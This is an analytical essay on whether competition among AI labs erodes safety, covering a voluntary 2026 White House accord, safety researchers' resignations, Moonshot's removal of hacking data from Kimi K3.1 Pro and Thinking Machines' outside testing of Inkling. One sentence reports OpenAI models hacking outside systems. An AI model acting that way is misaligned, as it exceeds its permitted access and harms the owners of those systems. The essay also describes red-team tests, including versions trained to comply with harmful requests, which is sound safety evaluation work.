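On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the pact is voluntary, and it contains no penalties. It also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects no slowdown from it.

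Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that safety is how companies earn trust. If customers reward safety, closely matched labs have a reason to welcome audits that let them prove they are safe. A simpler explanation for signing is that the companies hoped to avoid stricter rules, which the accord leaves open by mentioning future "laws or regulations". The terms are also undemanding enough that leading and trailing labs could all accept them. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

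The accord's effect will be hard to measure without figures on testing from before September. American developers that did not sign, such as Thinking Machines, would make a better comparison group than Moonshot, which also did not sign but operates under a different government and sells different products.

### What staff say

Employees see decisions that outsiders can't. In February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within a week. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, which he had joined earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. The State of AI reports his view that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead.

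That is first-hand testimony for the mechanism in which safety work takes time and rivals make delay more harmful to a lab. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders similarly say that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. But none of these people can compare the same lab with and without a close rival, and people who resign are more likely than their colleagues to think badly of their employer.

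Some complaints concern management more than competition. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). After Coxon's departure, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, said he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but he judged current models to be low-risk.

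Some critics have stayed at the labs. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy. Resignations would be better evidence if labs published how many safety researchers they employ and how often those researchers leave compared with other staff. A fast-growing lab could lose several well-known researchers and still have more people working on safety than a year earlier.

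### Labs that are behind

A discouraged follower might become more careful or take more risks, and Moonshot's handling of Kimi K3.1 Pro looks like the first response. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

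The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. Moonshot took a real precaution, probably at some sacrifice, and did more for safety than before. But the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one, so it may be more dangerous.

Moonshot's position in the race is only one possible reason it removed hacking knowledge during training. It published the model's weights on 4 November, and a lab can't monitor or cut off people who run a model on their own computers. Removing the knowledge is one of the few safeguards that might still work after release, whereas a closed lab can keep the ability and restrict who uses it. American agencies had also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September, which gave it a reason to look responsible, and few paying customers may have wanted the hacking skills. If other open-weight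 labs at a similar distance from the frontier didn't remove this knowledge, discouragement would be a poor explanation.

Thinking Machines, an American start-up, tested its open-weight model Inkling more thoroughly than a lab in a desperate hurry would. Clark reports that four outside organisations examined it before release for risks including weapons, hacking and loss of control. The company also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, to find out how much harm users could do with it. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did.

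A follower can pass that last test more easily than a leader because better models are already available. The same amount of testing may therefore delay a follower less, even if the two labs are equally careful. A fair comparison would count the weeks of testing each lab did per release and how often the results delayed or changed the model, separately for open and closed models.
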